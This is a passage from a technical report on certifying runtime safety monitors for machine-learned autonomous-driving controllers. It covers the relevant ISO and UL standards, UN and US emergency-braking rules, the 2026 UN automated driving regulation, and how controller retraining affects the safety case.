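A developer can follow four voluntary standards: ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. None of them requires a separate monitor, but a developer who relies on a monitor must justify doing so. The relevant law includes three UN regulations and a US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127.

| Instrument | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Second edition, 2018 |
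| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
| UN Regulation 152 | Emergency braking in cars and vans | In force since 2020 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force since 2021; extended to 130 km/h in 2023 |
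| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Cars that do all the driving | Adopted in June 2026 |
| FMVSS 127 | Emergency braking in new US cars | Issued in 2024; compliance date set for September 2029 |

ISO 21448 covers failures that ISO 26262 leaves out, such as a camera that can't see in low sun or a network that misclassifies a pedestrian. The developer looks for conditions that trigger such errors and has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown scenarios. A monitor can reduce the risk, but its own sensing needs the same analysis, which for a braking monitor must cover false detections as well as missed ones.

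ISO/PAS 8800 extends both approaches to components built with machine learning. It covers training data, architectural measures such as monitoring, and the observation of a component after release. A developer who argues that the monitor contains no machine learning can avoid most of this work for the monitor, but still has to do it for the controller.

Under UL 4600, the developer presents a safety case, which is a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence, and has it independently assessed. The standard has no fixed braking test or minimum mileage. The developer is expected to consider common causes of failure and to track indicators that would reveal a false assumption. For a monitor, one such indicator could be the number of times it had to apply full braking per 10,000 km.

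The rules for emergency braking are more specific. UN Regulation 152 requires the system to work at least between 10 and 60 km/h and to command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The system must also avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent. The car in the running example travels at 72 km/h, above the required speed range.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorway-type roads while the driver remains available to take over. It distinguishes two manoeuvres that correspond to different stages of a monitor. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car stops with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². If braking below 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre. It may end this manoeuvre only when the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off, so a monitor that released the brakes after a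 fixed time would break the rule.

FMVSS 127 requires new light vehicles in the United States to brake automatically for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (73 km/h). They must also avoid contact in specified tests at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so the compliance date may change.

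The US standard also has two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds more than 0.25 *g* of braking, or about 2.5 m/s².

Two tests can't show that false braking is rare. A monitor that brakes for one steel plate in ten would pass a single run nine times out of ten. When NHTSA proposed the tests in 2023, it described them as a baseline rather than as comprehensive. The deceleration limit also allows mild interventions. A monitor that blocks acceleration at every steel plate would pass, because a coasting car slows at only 0.3 m/s². The staged monitor described earlier, which begins by braking at 3 m/s², would fail if it responded to the plate.

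### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The broadest and newest of these rules date from 24 June 2026, when a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for cars that drive themselves without supervision. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, explains that the forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China supported the rules under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition.

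The working party's secretary told AFP that he expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates' news agency WAM, gives a date roughly one month after adoption. January 2027 is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

The regulation relies less on fixed tests than the rules for emergency braking do. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the regulation rests mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service. According to WAM, the car must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver and store safety-relevant data. An auditor must examine the manufacturer's safety management over the system's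 whole life.

The certify-the-monitor argument can be only one part of such a safety case. The manufacturer has to prove that the whole driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and showing that a monitor prevents every collision with a stationary obstacle leaves most of that unproved. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the March 2026 draft, authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, and would judge whether a simulation is credible. A manufacturer that submits a coverage figure from simulation therefore also needs evidence that the simulator produces realistic hazards.

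Some of the regulation's practical meaning will depend on guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that was due before the working party in mid-September 2026. The guidance could usefully clarify whether a blocked command counts as safety-relevant data, since a crash report may not show it.

### After the controller is retrained

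Companies retrain their controllers often, and each new version could invalidate part of the safety case. ISO 26262 already allows a supplier to develop a component before knowing which car it will go into, as long as the supplier writes down its assumptions and the carmaker later checks them. A monitor's developer can similarly write down its assumptions about the controller and check them again after every retraining.

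Even a small change can break an assumption. In the running example, the monitor brakes 40.4 m from the obstacle, based on the assumption that the controller never commands more than +1 m/s². If a retrained controller commands +2 m/s², the car gains more speed during the 0.3 s delay and needs about 41.5 m to stop. With the unchanged monitor, it would hit the obstacle at over 3.5 m/s. A monitor that limits every command to +1 m/s² would remove this dependence on the controller.

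| Claim in the safety case | What retraining does to it |
|---|---|
| The monitor's program follows its rules | The proof stands if the program and its inputs haven't changed |
| The brakes respond in 0.3 s and deliver 6 m/s² | The claim stands if the car hasn't changed |
| The monitor fails independently of the controller | The developer must argue it again if training used the monitor's corrections, or if the monitor uses any of the controller's output |
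| The monitor can act in time | The developer must check whether the new controller drives faster where obstacles may be hidden |
| The monitor catches enough hazards | The developer must measure coverage again, on the new controller's hazards |
| False interventions are rare and do little harm | The developer must measure them again, because the new controller may keep smaller gaps or drive in denser traffic |
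| The controller can safely resume driving | The developer must test the new controller from the states in which interventions leave the car |

Littlewood and Rushby's distinction between perfection and reliability helps explain the table. If the monitor is perfect for a condition, it catches every violation, whichever controller causes it. Retraining then changes only the controller's failure rate, and the assessor can put the new rate into the formula. A measured coverage of 99% may not hold after retraining, which is a strong reason to prove as much of the monitor as possible and measure only the sensing.

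To show with 95% confidence that the monitor's coverage is at least 99%, the developer needs it to catch 299 hazards in a row. A controller that creates one hazard per 100,000 km would have to drive about 30 million km to produce that many. No company can drive that far before each release, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, supported by silent running on the road and a gradual introduction to the fleet.

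The legal procedure for updating software differs between countries. Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer must have an audited process for deciding whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, so they don't need federal permission to release a new version, but they must recall the software if it is defective.

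If the new controller is so good that the monitor now causes more crashes than it prevents, the developer has to change the monitor, and the old version's proof and tests no longer fully apply. Littlewood and Rushby are stricter about a monitor that fails during its final assessment, and think the developer must then replace the whole channel, because a single failure disproves the claim of perfection.
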